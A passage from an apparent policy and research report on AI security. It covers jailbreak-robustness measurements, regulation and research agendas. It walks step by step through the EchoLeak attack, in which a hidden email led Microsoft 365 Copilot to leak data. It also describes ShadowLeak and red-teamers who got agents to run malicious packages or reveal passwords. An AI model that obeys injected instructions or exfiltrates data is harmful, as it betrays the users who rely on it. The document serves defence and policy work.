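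Testers attacked each design with sets of eight questions. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that gets usefully detailed answers to more than five of the eight.

| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Computation compared with the old design | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
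| Two stages, no probe | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Production version | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues call the production version the most robust of the four, but a single vulnerability is weak evidence for that. If it were just as vulnerable as the previous generation, testers would still find at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts about 12% of the time. The three newer designs together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the previous generation's rate. This is better evidence that reading the prompt and answer together helps, although the questions and rewards changed between tests.

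The production version needs about a fortieth as much computation as the first exchange classifier, and Anthropic uses it to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5. It refused 0.05% of queries in a month-long trial on real traffic.

Attackers can still break classifiers of this kind. Outside experts found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage design, though it took a lot of work and automated tools. In February 2026 UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The published classifiers also cover only a few kinds of weapon, so they would not stop a stranger's message from hijacking an email assistant.

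This transfer was easier than most because the same company did the research and sold the product, and it could run classifiers alongside a model without retraining it. The forbidden subject also has few legitimate uses, so blocking it inconveniences few customers.

### How long a universal jailbreak takes to find

UK AISI measures safeguards by how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. For requests about biological misuse, the first took 10 minutes to break with a publicly known method. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new method. AISI attributes the improvement to extra layers of protection, including Constitutional Classifiers, and to companies' greater efforts to find and fix jailbreaks. It still found a universal jailbreak in every system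 it tested.

Progress varies widely by type of harm. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the leader of AISI's red team, describes one model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. In data from a public competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' robustness, and AISI concludes that the developer's effort matters most.

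The more recent figures are for hacking, so they don't extend the biological series. The Decoder reported that in 2026 AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied. AISI also found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to the security vendor Penligent's account of OpenAI's system card.

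These testers often know more than a criminal would. For an earlier test of its biological safeguards, OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes, models without some of the usual protections, and access to the reasoning of its monitoring models. It also switched off individual safeguards so that AISI could test the others separately. Such access helps a developer find weaknesses before release, but work that takes an expert seven hours could take an outsider without it much longer.

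The nonprofit FAR.AI instead measured the cost of finding a jailbreak with publicly known techniques. It combined more than 60 of them into 1,500 attacks on each of four models. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, where finding one cost about $58, and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, where finding one cost about $278. The search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so finding one by this method would cost more than $14,200.

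AISI's experts broke GPT-5.6 before launch, while FAR.AI searched for attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in July and found none. The results are compatible because OpenAI had already blocked the attacks that AISI reported, and FAR.AI used only public techniques. They suggest that the best safeguards now stop an attacker who combines known techniques, but probably not a skilled team that invents new ones.

### EchoLeak, a flaw that went through the usual process

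The patch route begins when someone reports a particular flaw. In January 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security found that they could steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a user's email and work files, by sending the user one message. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack:

1. The attacker sends an employee an email that reads like ordinary business instructions to a person. Microsoft's classifier for prompt injections does not recognise it.
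2. The employee later asks Copilot a question. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents, and follows its instructions to put sensitive information into a web address and not to mention the email.
3. Copilot's software removes outside links from answers, but it recognises only one of two common formats. The attacker uses the other.
4. The address belongs to an image. The chat window loads images automatically, so the user does not have to click.
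5. The browser refuses images from servers that Microsoft has not approved. The attacker therefore sends the request through a Microsoft Teams service that is on the approved list and fetches whatever address it receives.

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft privately. Microsoft began repairs in the spring and finished them on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. On 11 June, the flaw became public as CVE-2025-32711, its number in a worldwide catalogue of vulnerabilities. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer. On the public record, EchoLeak was a demonstration by researchers, although Reddy and Gujral call it the first real-world exploit of its kind.

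As part of the repair, Microsoft reportedly added options that stop Copilot from using outside communications in some situations, though Copilot may then miss relevant information. Microsoft also began removing embedded images and the second kind of link from incoming content.

Similar leaks keep appearing. More than a year before EchoLeak became public, a researcher got Copilot to collect data from an inbox and hide it in a link, though the user had to click the link. *Trust No AI* (2024) dates that discovery to February 2024 and the fix to July. It also describes a leak through links in Amazon Q for Business, which Amazon stopped by no longer displaying the links. ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's research agent, let an attacker hide an instruction in an email that made the agent send private mail to the attacker's web address. OpenAI received the report in June 2025 and fixed the flaw in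 early August. The request carrying the data came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer might have seen no trace of it on its own network.

### Why learned behaviour is hard to patch

The usual process assumes that a maker can reproduce a flaw, correct the code and tell users which versions are safe. It suited EchoLeak because the last three steps of the attack depended on ordinary software. Engineers could update the link filter to recognize a second format and check that the change worked.

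The first two steps are harder to fix because no single line of code causes a classifier to miss a malicious message or a model to follow the instructions in one. Microsoft could train its classifier on the EchoLeak email, but an attacker could reword it, and nobody can test every wording. Retraining the model may also damage unrelated behaviour, as it did for the hardened agent that stopped fetching verification codes.

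It is therefore hard to tell when a learned flaw is fixed. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times after AISI broke GPT-5.5, but AISI could not confirm how well the final version worked. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI reproduced and blocked the specific jailbreaks, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

Companies may also disagree that a flaw exists. Willison cites a researcher who reported that Google's programming tool Antigravity could leak data through image links. The researcher said Google classed this as intended behaviour.

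The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a common scale for rating jailbreaks that help with hacking. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* explains that it gives zero to three points for each of four properties:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do;
- how many kinds of hacking it works for;
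- how easy it is to use;
- how easy it is to discover.

The first property limits the final rating, because a jailbreak that offers nothing beyond existing tools does little harm. The same jailbreak may therefore get a lower rating in two years, when freely available tools have improved. The forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the draft before then. A shared scale would help companies decide what to repair first, but it would not show whether a repair has worked.

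A report also has to reach everyone affected. If the same wording hijacks the models of four companies, a report to one of them leaves the customers of the other three exposed. One proposal is a shared channel that would pass each report to every developer whose product might have the same weakness.

Another proposal is a legal safe harbour, in which companies promise not to sue or suspend people who test their products in good faith and follow agreed rules. Testers may need this protection because their work can breach a product's terms of use. Anthropic's participants had an invitation, and AISI shares its findings with companies, which then "try to fix it, report something back to us", as the head of its red team told The Indian Express in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. An independent researcher who happens to find a flaw has neither arrangement. Malicious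 users can also claim to be testing, so a safe harbour needs rules about how much data a tester may take and when to stop.

### Whether anyone has adopted CaMeL-style designs

Restricting what an agent can do avoids some of these problems, since an engineer can check a permission rule exactly. But according to a sponsored article published by SC Media in August 2026, no mainstream agent harness had adopted designs like CaMeL, which keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans. A harness is the software that runs a model and connects it to tools. The article's examples included Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini CLI.

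The claim was out of date by then. It first appeared in McKerchar's *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos that was online by 12 May. On 20 May, Microsoft added a related design, FIDES, to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), FIDES labels each piece of content by how trustworthy and how confidential it is, and checks the labels before a tool runs. By default, it also hides untrusted text from the main model and has a second model without tools read it.

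Microsoft's *Information-flow control* illustrates the labels with an email assistant. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who is not allowed to see them, has asked Alex about them. Each message carries a list of the people who may read it. Anything the assistant writes after reading both may go only to people on both lists:

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

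The assistant therefore cannot answer Marco without Alex's approval. If Priya had copied Marco in, the result would be {Alex, Marco} and the assistant could send the reply. Because the labels cover everything the assistant has read, the rule would also block a harmless reply to Marco about lunch.

Microsoft and GitHub have built similar checks into GitHub's command-line programming agent, though the checks do not yet cover all of its tools. All these features are experimental, and developers have to switch them on. Chrome's second model also draws on CaMeL and sees only a description of each proposed action, but the check still relies on a model's judgement, so it gives no firm guarantee. The original claim was too strong by August, but it would have been fair to say that mainstream agents did not use such designs by default.

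Part of the reason is the work involved. When a tool does not supply its own labels, a developer using Microsoft's experimental gateway has to describe the structure of the tool's results, write a function that carries labels from the request to the result, and write or choose a policy. In Agent Framework, any data source that a developer forgets to label counts as trusted and public. This repeats a mistake made in defending against cross-site scripting, where protections that developers had to remember to apply often failed. Microsoft is considering a stricter default.

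*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists other obstacles for large companies, including delays and a growing number of policies to maintain. It also questions CaMeL's assumption that the user's own request is safe, because an attacker can persuade an employee to paste in a malicious one.

### What testers find in working agents

Most agents have much simpler weaknesses. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* summarises six months of red-teaming, up to July 2026, on agents that ranged from programming tools to assistants that run all day. Where the testers could exploit an agent, they usually found the same four failures:

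- Anyone on the internal network could give the agent orders, even if it held one employee's passwords.
- The agent had tools that could run any code an attacker supplied.
- Nothing limited which outside servers the agent could contact.
- Passwords and access keys lay unencrypted where the agent could read them.

The most common protection was instructing the model to avoid risky behaviour, sometimes with a second model to judge its actions. The testers often got past this by claiming to be administrators or to be debugging. They also asked agents to install a software package that looked routine but ran malicious code during installation. In one case, an agent wrote and ran the program that gave the testers control of its machine.

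Ordinary controls clearly helped. Agents that ignored unauthorised users were much harder to attack, and limits on outside connections slowed the testers. But one control could not replace another. When the testers could not send passwords out over the network, they could often persuade the agent to reveal them in the chat.

NVIDIA doesn't report how many agents it tested or how often each failure occurred, so these findings cannot show how common the failures are across the industry. They do show that attackers could exploit some working agents without the advanced methods in recent research.

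### Missing research, cost and neglect

Fixing two of NVIDIA's failures takes little away from the user. An email assistant works just as well if only its owner can give it instructions and a separate program holds its passwords. Where companies have not taken these steps, the most likely reason is neglect or a rush to release a product.

The other two remedies make agents less useful. A programming agent has to run code, and a research agent has to visit websites that nobody listed in advance. McKerchar says companies have abandoned trials of agents because the restrictions left the agents too little to do. This loss of usefulness may also explain why most harnesses switch off sandboxes, which confine an agent to part of a computer, by default. Research on fitting permissions to each task would help.

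Making a defence practical is also partly a research problem. Anthropic's classifiers became practical only after further work reduced refusals and computation. That work included new ideas, such as the probe, as well as routine engineering. A paper that cuts the running cost of a known defence by 90% may protect more people than one that introduces a slightly stronger defence.

FAR.AI argues that companies could use existing engineering to prevent the jailbreak weaknesses it found. The gap between the four models supports this, because two developers had done so. But Sharma and colleagues left out some details of their method for security reasons, so a rival that wanted to copy their defence would have to repeat part of the research.

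Companies also have weaker reasons to stop jailbreaks than to stop prompt injections. An injection usually harms the customer, who may then switch products, whereas a jailbreak that helps someone build a weapon harms strangers. An attacker refused by one model can also turn to a less protected one. Anthropic and OpenAI can make their own models expensive to break, but that gives the public limited protection while another capable model can be broken for $58.

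## How research results reach standards and law

Competition for customers gives a company little reason to prevent jailbreaks that harm people who aren't its customers. A law or a standard can provide that reason. Companies must obey laws, while standards are published sets of requirements that they usually follow by choice. A standard can become binding in practice if a law relies on it or a customer writes it into a contract. The people who write laws and standards need to know which defences work.

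### From a literature review to a European standard

The British government commissioned research before it wrote its rules, so the route from research to rules is fairly easy to follow. *Study of Research and Guidance on the Cyber Security of AI*, written for the government by Martinez del Rincon, Nowroozi and colleagues at Queen's University Belfast, covers the years 2013 to 2023. The team screened about 18,000 publications and analysed 415 of them: 323 academic papers, 41 documents from standards bodies, 31 industry reports and 20 government documents.

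Their findings offered little that officials could turn directly into requirements. Much of the academic work on attacks assumed unrealistic conditions, with 60% of the papers giving the attacker full knowledge of the model and 25% letting the attacker interfere easily with training. The team found no defence evaluated outside a laboratory or simulation, and no evidence that companies had deployed the academic solutions. Hardly any academic papers gave practical guidance, because the leading venues expect theoretical contributions. Guidance from governments, companies and standards bodies covered stages that academics neglected, such as deployment and monitoring, but it was mostly based on expert judgement rather than experiments.

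The work then went through four stages:

1. In May 2024 the UK government's *Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI* set out a draft code. Officials based it on guidelines that the National Cyber Security Centre had published six months earlier. They also drew on the Belfast review, a second literature review, a risk assessment and a survey of 350 businesses.
2. In January 2025, after 123 responses, the government issued the final version, the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025). It has 13 principles and is voluntary.
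3. In April 2025 the European standards body ETSI published a technical specification that grew out of the Code. A companion document, ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), followed in May.
4. In December 2025 the specification became a full European Standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any standard that conflicted with it.

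The Code and the standard mostly refer to government agencies, companies, and catalogues of attacks from NIST, MITRE and OWASP, rather than to individual research papers. The guide cites a few papers directly, including one on guardrails for language models and one on whether red-teaming works. Research therefore reaches the rules mainly through people who summarise it, and this takes time. The December 2025 standard refers to the 2023 edition of NIST's taxonomy, which NIST had replaced in March 2025. The Belfast team's search terms for academic papers included poisoning, backdoors and membership inference, but not prompt injection or jailbreaks.

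### A requirement with a research finding behind it

The requirement most clearly linked to research covers training data from the public web. The Code notes that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all, so it requires them to document where and how they got public training data and how the model uses it. It also recommends recording at least the source, such as each page's web address, and the date and time of the download. ETSI kept both provisions.

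The download date matters because an attacker can buy a domain listed in a dataset and replace its content. Suppose investigators report that an attacker took over a site on 3 March. A developer whose records show a download on 10 February probably has the original pages, while one who downloaded them on 20 March has to investigate. A developer with no recorded dates cannot tell which case applies.

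The May 2024 draft of the Code required developers to validate that public training data would not compromise their security. Nobody knew how to do that reliably, and later poisoning experiments have not made it look easier. The final Code still requires checks on data, but it replaced validation with record-keeping, which any developer can do. The Code cites no paper for its reasoning, so the requirement can be traced to a finding that many researchers share but not to a particular study.

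The records show when a developer fetched a page but not what the page contained. A cryptographic hash of each download would help to establish that. The records are useful only after somebody has discovered and reported the attack, and the developer may then have to retrain the model. Recording the address and time, the most useful details, is only recommended.

Some of the other changes between the draft and the final Code are harder to defend in the light of later research:

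| Subject | Draft, May 2024 | Final Code, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Public training data | Developers must validate that it will not compromise security | Developers must document its origin and use |
| Security training for staff | Organisations must review the content at least every six months | Organisations must review it regularly, for instance when substantial new threats emerge |
| Model outputs | Safeguards must include non-AI components and processes | No equivalent requirement |
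| Testing | Evaluations should include red-teaming or other adversarial testing | Developers must carry out a security assessment, and should use independent testers |

The draft's requirement on model outputs was close to a demand for system-level defences. The final Code drops this general requirement but keeps one important part of the idea, which is that an AI system may have only the permissions it needs on other systems. The change to testing also matters, because under the final wording the maker of an email assistant could comply by running a static benchmark and calling it a security assessment.

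The UK government's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) explains why the Code is not more specific. Many respondents wanted more detail, but officials did not want to be prescriptive, so they put the detail in a separate guide. They also said that a majority supported the existing level of detail, but 45% of those who answered thought the draft had enough detail, 32% thought it did not, and the rest did not know.

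### The European Union: the law came before the standards

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, is binding. Article 15 requires "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. The article also requires providers, where appropriate, to take measures against "data poisoning", "model poisoning" (tampering with pre-trained components), "adversarial examples or model evasion", and "confidentiality attacks or model flaws".

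The article takes its names for attacks from the research literature, which shows that research can reach legislation. It took no defences from research, and the Act leaves those to standards. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one written at the European Commission's request and listed in the EU's Official Journal, can presume that it meets the corresponding requirement.

This arrangement works only if the standards exist. In their review, Martinez del Rincon and colleagues found that two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, had accepted the Commission's request, but that their item on technical solutions for AI-specific vulnerabilities was still at a preliminary stage. The researchers also warned that the Act would require solutions to unsolved technical problems. According to a presentation by Cadzow, ETSI planned to analyse the gaps between the Act's needs and ETSI's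 programme of work. The standard that ETSI adopted in December 2025 relates its categories of company to those in the Act, but does not state that following it satisfies Article 15.

The original Act applied Article 15 to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing this, partly because the standards were late. The new date would be December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The proposal put the original date in doubt, so companies should rely on the date in the Act's current consolidated text.

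Article 15 would probably not cover the email assistant, because summarising mail is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. It could cover an assistant that a company used to rank emailed job applications.

### The United States: questions before requirements

In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, asked the public how to measure and improve the security of AI agents. *Assessing Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence* (Mackoul, 2026) summarises the reply from the Computing Community Consortium and the Computing Research Association, which represent computing researchers.

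Much of the reply consists of open questions about how a user should delegate passwords and other credentials to an agent, who is accountable when security fails, and how to stop one compromised agent from misleading others. The researchers recommend studying how far agents can police other agents. They also want to re-examine fuzz testing, in which testers feed a program large numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks, because an agent's behaviour changes with its context.

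Some of their advice is ready for use. They ask NIST to explain what it expects from "human-in-the-loop" practices, in which a person supervises or approves an AI system's actions, and to create incentives for companies to consider security from the design stage. The explanation would help with an existing problem, which is that a company can claim human oversight for its email assistant even if users click "approve" on every message without reading it.

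The government asked for practices and methods, but these researchers mostly replied with a research programme. Companies and security firms may have had more to offer on current practice, but the response suggests that in early 2026 there was little settled research on which to base a detailed rule for agents.

The centre started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February to support industry-led standards and research on agent security and identity. NIST has since published the draft taxonomy with its index of attacks on agents, and joint guidance with NSA and CISA on preparing for incidents in which an agent breaks its operator's controls. These documents help companies describe attacks and respond to failures, but they do not set a test that a product such as an email assistant has to pass.

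### What became of the 2023 recommendations

The American request came nearly three years after a group of specialists set out what governments and companies should do. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023) reported on a July 2022 workshop held by centres at Georgetown and Stanford universities. The participants came from companies, universities, law and government. Most of their 11 recommendations concerned institutions and habits, because they thought the problem might be as much social as technological.

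The table gives the state of nine of them by late 2026.

| Recommendation | What has happened |
|---|---|
| Manage security risks throughout a system's life | The UK Code and the ETSI standard require it, but both are voluntary |
| Extend existing processes for handling vulnerabilities to AI | Partly adopted: EchoLeak went through the usual process, but flaws in learned behaviour fit it badly |
| Consult researchers on bias and robustness | Little sign in the British work: the Belfast review put bias outside its scope |
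| Share information about attacks | Partly adopted: US agencies and companies have held a joint exercise, but a channel to every affected developer is still a proposal |
| Build security in from the start | Adopted in the Code and the standard, often neglected in practice, as NVIDIA's testers found |
| Be open about high-risk systems | Partly adopted: under the ETSI standard, users must learn of threats that developers cannot resolve |
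| Bring AI researchers and security practitioners together | Incomplete: the computing researchers asked for the same thing in 2026 |
| Give public support to AI security, including open tools | Public bodies offer free testing tools, though few developers of agents have strong attack tools |
| Provide test beds and audits | Partly adopted: UK AISI tests leading models, and NIST offers a test platform called Dioptra |

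The second row shows the most visible change. In September 2022, Musser and colleagues knew of only one entry in the US National Vulnerability Database that described a flaw in a machine learning model. By 2025, a flaw like EchoLeak could receive an identification number and a severity score through the usual process.

The two legal recommendations are harder to judge. The first was that US agencies should explain how AI vulnerabilities fall within their powers and set minimum security standards. NIST has produced guidance, but it is not a regulator and cannot make anyone follow it. The second, which required no action, was to leave the anti-hacking laws unchanged, because many attacks on AI require no unauthorised access to a computer and a new offence could easily cover too much. Continuing proposals for a safe harbour suggest that people who test AI systems in good faith are still unsure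 of their legal position.

The report may not have caused these changes. NIST had already released its framework for managing AI risks in January 2023, for example, and the British work started from other guidelines. Recommendations were easiest to adopt when a company could comply by writing a policy or following a procedure. Those that needed lasting cooperation or a reliable way to measure security have made less progress.

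### Lists of attacks and the word "appropriate"

Rule-makers in a changing field can list the attacks that companies must consider. Auditors can easily check compliance, for example by asking to see the section on data poisoning, but the list starts to go out of date as soon as it is published. ETSI requires companies to analyse threats to their systems, and recommends that they cover attacks "such as data poisoning, model inversion, and membership inference". (Model inversion means working out sensitive information about the training data from a model's outputs.) These examples omit prompt injection, which appears only in the standard's introduction, although the attack had been named more than three years earlier and had affected many products.

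The words "such as" mean that the list is not exhaustive, so a conscientious company would add prompt injection. But a careless company could consider only the three named attacks, which are less likely against the email assistant, and miss prompt injection, the most worrying threat to it.

A law can instead require protection in general terms. Article 15 of the AI Act does this and also names specific attacks. Its reference to third parties who alter a system's outputs covers a stranger's hidden instructions, even though the Act does not mention prompt injection. General wording therefore still applies as new attacks appear, but it gives companies little guidance on what they must do. "Appropriate" protection against poisoning has a clear meaning only if some known defence works well at a reasonable cost. If none exists, the company, its auditor and eventually a court have to decide what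 the law required.

Wording that sounds strict has the same problem. Both the UK Code and the ETSI standard require developers to design AI systems to "withstand adversarial AI attacks". "Withstand" must mean something less than resisting every attack, because both documents also state that extra risk will remain in AI systems whatever controls a company applies. A literal reading would rule out any email assistant that relies on a current language model, since capable attackers can still fool the best of them. Neither document specifies how much less than full resistance is enough. ETSI has a separate specification for assessing conformity, but an assessor still has to choose an attacker, a number of attempts and an acceptable failure rate.

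Some requirements avoid both problems because they limit what a system can do, whatever attack it faces. The provision on permissions is the best example. A company that stops its assistant from contacting unknown servers limits the harm from prompt injection, backdoors, ordinary mistakes and attacks that nobody has invented yet. An auditor can check the restriction without testing the model. But the provision works only to the extent that someone can say which permissions are necessary. For an agent that takes on arbitrary tasks, that is still a research problem, and a company could argue that its assistant needs every permission it has.

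### Three ways to keep a rule current

The simplest way to fix an outdated rule is to revise it. The British government promised to review its Code when the technology, risks or regulations changed, and to bring it into line with the ETSI standard. Martinez del Rincon and colleagues recommended updating standards continuously as research improves.

This process can be slow. In the British case, the literature search ended in December 2023, the first ETSI specification appeared 16 months later, and the European Standard followed eight months after that. This pace is fast enough to add a new class of attack to a list, but too slow for anything that depends on how strong current attackers are. Google's tests of Gemini showed that a single better attacking model can make an earlier result out of date.

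ETSI keeps broad requirements in the standard and examples in the guide, so in principle it can update the examples without reopening the requirements. Changing the requirements often would be hard on companies, which need some stability. A small firm that has just paid for an assessment will not welcome new requirements six months later, and assessors also have to keep up with the changes.

**Outcome tests.** A rule could instead specify a result, for example that attacks may succeed in no more than 5% of test scenarios, and let each company choose its own defence. Companies could then use any method that achieves the result, including those invented after legislators wrote the rule.

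It also requires a large enough test. Suppose attacks succeed against a product in 5% of scenarios. The chance that 40 randomly chosen scenarios produce no successful attack is 0.95^40, or about 13%, so a product slightly worse than the limit could still get a perfect score. To bring that chance below 5%, testers need at least 59 scenarios, because 0.95^59 is about 4.8%. If an attack succeeds during the test, they need more scenarios to reach the same confidence.

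The choice of attacker is a bigger problem. Anthropic's models changed places in the ranking when the attacker improved, so a legal limit would have no fixed meaning unless the rule specified the attacker. If it did, companies could pass by training their models against that attacker, without making them much safer against others.

An independent body that kept its attacks private and renewed them regularly could reduce this problem. Musser and colleagues cited the Face Recognition Vendor Test as a possible model. It is a continuing voluntary programme that developers of facial recognition can use to look for bias in their products. They suggested that governments pick a few high-risk uses of AI and build similar tools for security. Any certificate should carry a date and describe the attacker the system was tested against, because last year's result may be a poor guide to security against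 this year's attackers.

**The state of the art.** A rule can also refer to current knowledge without describing it. Under Article 8 of the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must take into account the "generally acknowledged state of the art" when meeting the Act's requirements. The duty becomes stricter as defences improve, without new legislation.

A legal requirement to use the state of the art is least reliable against new attacks, where it is most needed. In the summer of 2025, a company could have read the literature on prompt injection, chosen a defence with a reported attack success rate near zero and claimed to be using the state of the art. That autumn, adaptive attacks broke twelve such defences. The company would have followed the best published advice and still had little protection. Some of the most effective methods may also be trade secrets, in which case a small firm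 cannot find out what the state of the art is.

The phrase would be more useful if claims about it had to be based on adaptive tests. Even then, it needs a fallback for problems that have no good defence. The ETSI standard provides a mild one. Developers must tell the companies that operate their systems about threats the developers cannot resolve, and those companies must tell users. But warning users that a stranger's message might take over an assistant does little to help most of them. A stronger fallback would limit what the system may do, for instance by requiring a person's approval before an assistant sends confidential information to a new address.

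### Whether rules can come too early

The participants in the 2022 workshop thought it too soon for comprehensive legislation on liability for AI vulnerabilities, because the law was still poorly understood. A related worry is that once a rule requires a particular defence, auditors look for it, suppliers sell it, and companies spend their security budgets on it. They would all then have reasons to keep the defence even if researchers broke it.

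This could have happened with prompt injection if a government had required every AI assistant in 2024 to include a classifier for hidden instructions. Companies would have bought products like those that adaptive attacks broke a year later. A firm that preferred to separate the model that reads mail from the model that can send it might have had to buy a classifier as well or fail its audit.

This is a strong argument against rules that prescribe model-level defences. It applies less to the UK Code, which names hardly any specific defence for the model itself and so could not have entrenched the wrong classifier. The Code's weakness is instead that companies can satisfy much of it without being secure.

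Waiting to set rules can also entrench bad practice. Meanwhile, companies choose designs, agree on shared protocols and get customers used to assistants with wide permissions. In the survey behind the British proposals, 47% of organisations that used AI had no security practices specific to it. A basic requirement to keep an inventory, limit permissions and prepare for incidents is unlikely to replace better practices at these organisations.

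Timing also matters for requirements that developers cannot meet retroactively. A developer can replace a poor classifier later, but one who did not record when each page was downloaded cannot reconstruct the dates after a poisoning attack is discovered. The same applies to logs of an agent's actions. Early rules are easiest to justify for records, permissions, disclosure and recovery, since these remain useful whichever defences eventually succeed. A rule that requires a particular classifier or training method should have an expiry date and be renewed only if its supporters show that the required defence still withstands current attacks.

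## What a research agenda for defending learned systems needs

Legislators and standards bodies can require only the defences that somebody knows how to build. Researchers still have no dependable way to defend against poisoned training data or to secure agents that take on arbitrary tasks. Several organisations have therefore started to draw up research agendas that set priorities for this work. The two most detailed AI security agendas of 2026 overlap surprisingly little.

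### Five problems from AI Forge

AI Forge is a research programme run by DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation helps them run it. University teams will do the research, with access to leading models and large amounts of computing power. The programme's guide, DARPA's *AI Forge*, draws on a January 2026 workshop with eight leading AI companies and officials from more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies. It concentrates on problems that companies neglect because solving them brings no quick profit. One of its three research areas, adversarial robustness, has five challenges.

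A research agenda needs to address compromised training data. DARPA thinks nobody can guarantee the integrity of data gathered from the whole internet, so it wants models that stay safe even when some of their data is poisoned. Researchers might limit how much any part of the data can influence the model, or develop tests that detect a backdoor's effects even when nobody can find the poisoned data. They must specify the kind of poisoning and the stage of training at which it happens.

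A convincing solution would show that no set of, say, 250 documents could change the model's behaviour in some important respect. For a small classifier this is possible. The developer splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each part and lets the models vote. Each poisoned document falls into one part, so *k* documents can corrupt at most *k* models. A corrupted model can take a vote from the leading answer and give it to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. The result is therefore safe if

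lead > 2*k*

For 250 documents, the lead must exceed 500 votes, so the developer needs at least 501 models, each trained on about a five-hundredth of the data. That might be acceptable for a junk filter, but it is unworkable for a large language model. Researchers would have to find a similar guarantee that is far less demanding, or a weaker one that still rules out the most harmful behaviour.

Researchers next need to defend systems against attackers who interact with them repeatedly and learn from each reply. DARPA expects some of these attackers to be AI systems that send thousands of probes a second. It wants researchers to model what such attackers know and how they might run a long campaign, then build defences that use these models to recognise probing as it happens. The defences should make attacks take more effort while keeping the system usable.

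Researchers would therefore have to report how much harder the defence makes a successful attack and how many legitimate users it obstructs. The hardest case is an attacker who practises on a private copy of the email assistant. A defence that reacts to suspicious behaviour also gives attackers something new to exploit. If the assistant stops handling mail after three suspicious messages, any stranger can shut it down by sending three. The tests should include attackers who trigger the defence on purpose.

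An attacker who controls one agent in a group can use it to deceive the others. DARPA asks for protocols that provably work with untrustworthy participants, and for designs that let the group finish its main task after losing some members. Computer scientists have studied a similar problem since about 1980. In its basic form, where members exchange unsigned messages, a group needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to reach agreement when *f* of them may lie in any way, so it needs at least four to tolerate one liar.

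This result helps only if agents fail independently. Suppose an injection has a 5% chance of hijacking each of four agents. If the agents fail independently, the chance that it hijacks two or more is about 1.4%. But if all four run on the same model and react identically, the injection hijacks all of them 5% of the time, and the group is no safer than a single agent. A team that proposes a protocol would have to measure how often its agents fail together, for instance by giving them all the same injections.

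In continual learning, a model keeps learning from new data while it is in use. An attacker can poison that data a little at a time. DARPA holds that the benefits outweigh the risks, because periodic retraining is often too slow for military needs. It asks for ways to tell hostile data from data that reflects ordinary changes in the world, and for "unlearning", which removes the influence of malicious data without retraining the model from scratch.

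A solution would have to limit total drift as well as the size of each change. Suppose a junk filter rejects any daily update that raises its threshold by more than 1%. An attacker who raises it by 0.9% a day passes every check, but after 100 days the threshold is about 2.4 times its original value. To test unlearning, researchers can train a second model without the malicious data and check that the two behave alike, including when the trigger is present. They should also compare continual learning with weekly retraining on checked data. An office email assistant would probably lose little by waiting a week, so DARPA's judgement about the benefits does not apply to every product.

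Finally, DARPA wants benchmarks credible enough for officials to rely on when deciding whether to certify a system. They should cover adaptive attacks, use realistic threat models and give repeatable results. NIST recommends competitions between human red-teamers to keep up with attackers who adapt, but nobody can repeat a competition exactly. The best evidence for a benchmark would be that its scores predict how well systems resist later attacks. Researchers could rank ten systems, wait six months, attack them again with the best new attacker and see whether the order holds. The ranking of Anthropic's models changed when Gray Swan improved its attacker, so a benchmark based on the earlier attacker would have failed this test. Without a benchmark that passes, it will be hard to tell whether anyone has solved the other four problems.

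### Eighteen priorities from interviews and a workshop

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, cover a much wider field. Most of the group work at Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, or at RAND, a policy research organisation. They chose their priorities in four steps:

1. They interviewed five experts, out of 30 they had invited, and compiled a list of 60 possible projects.
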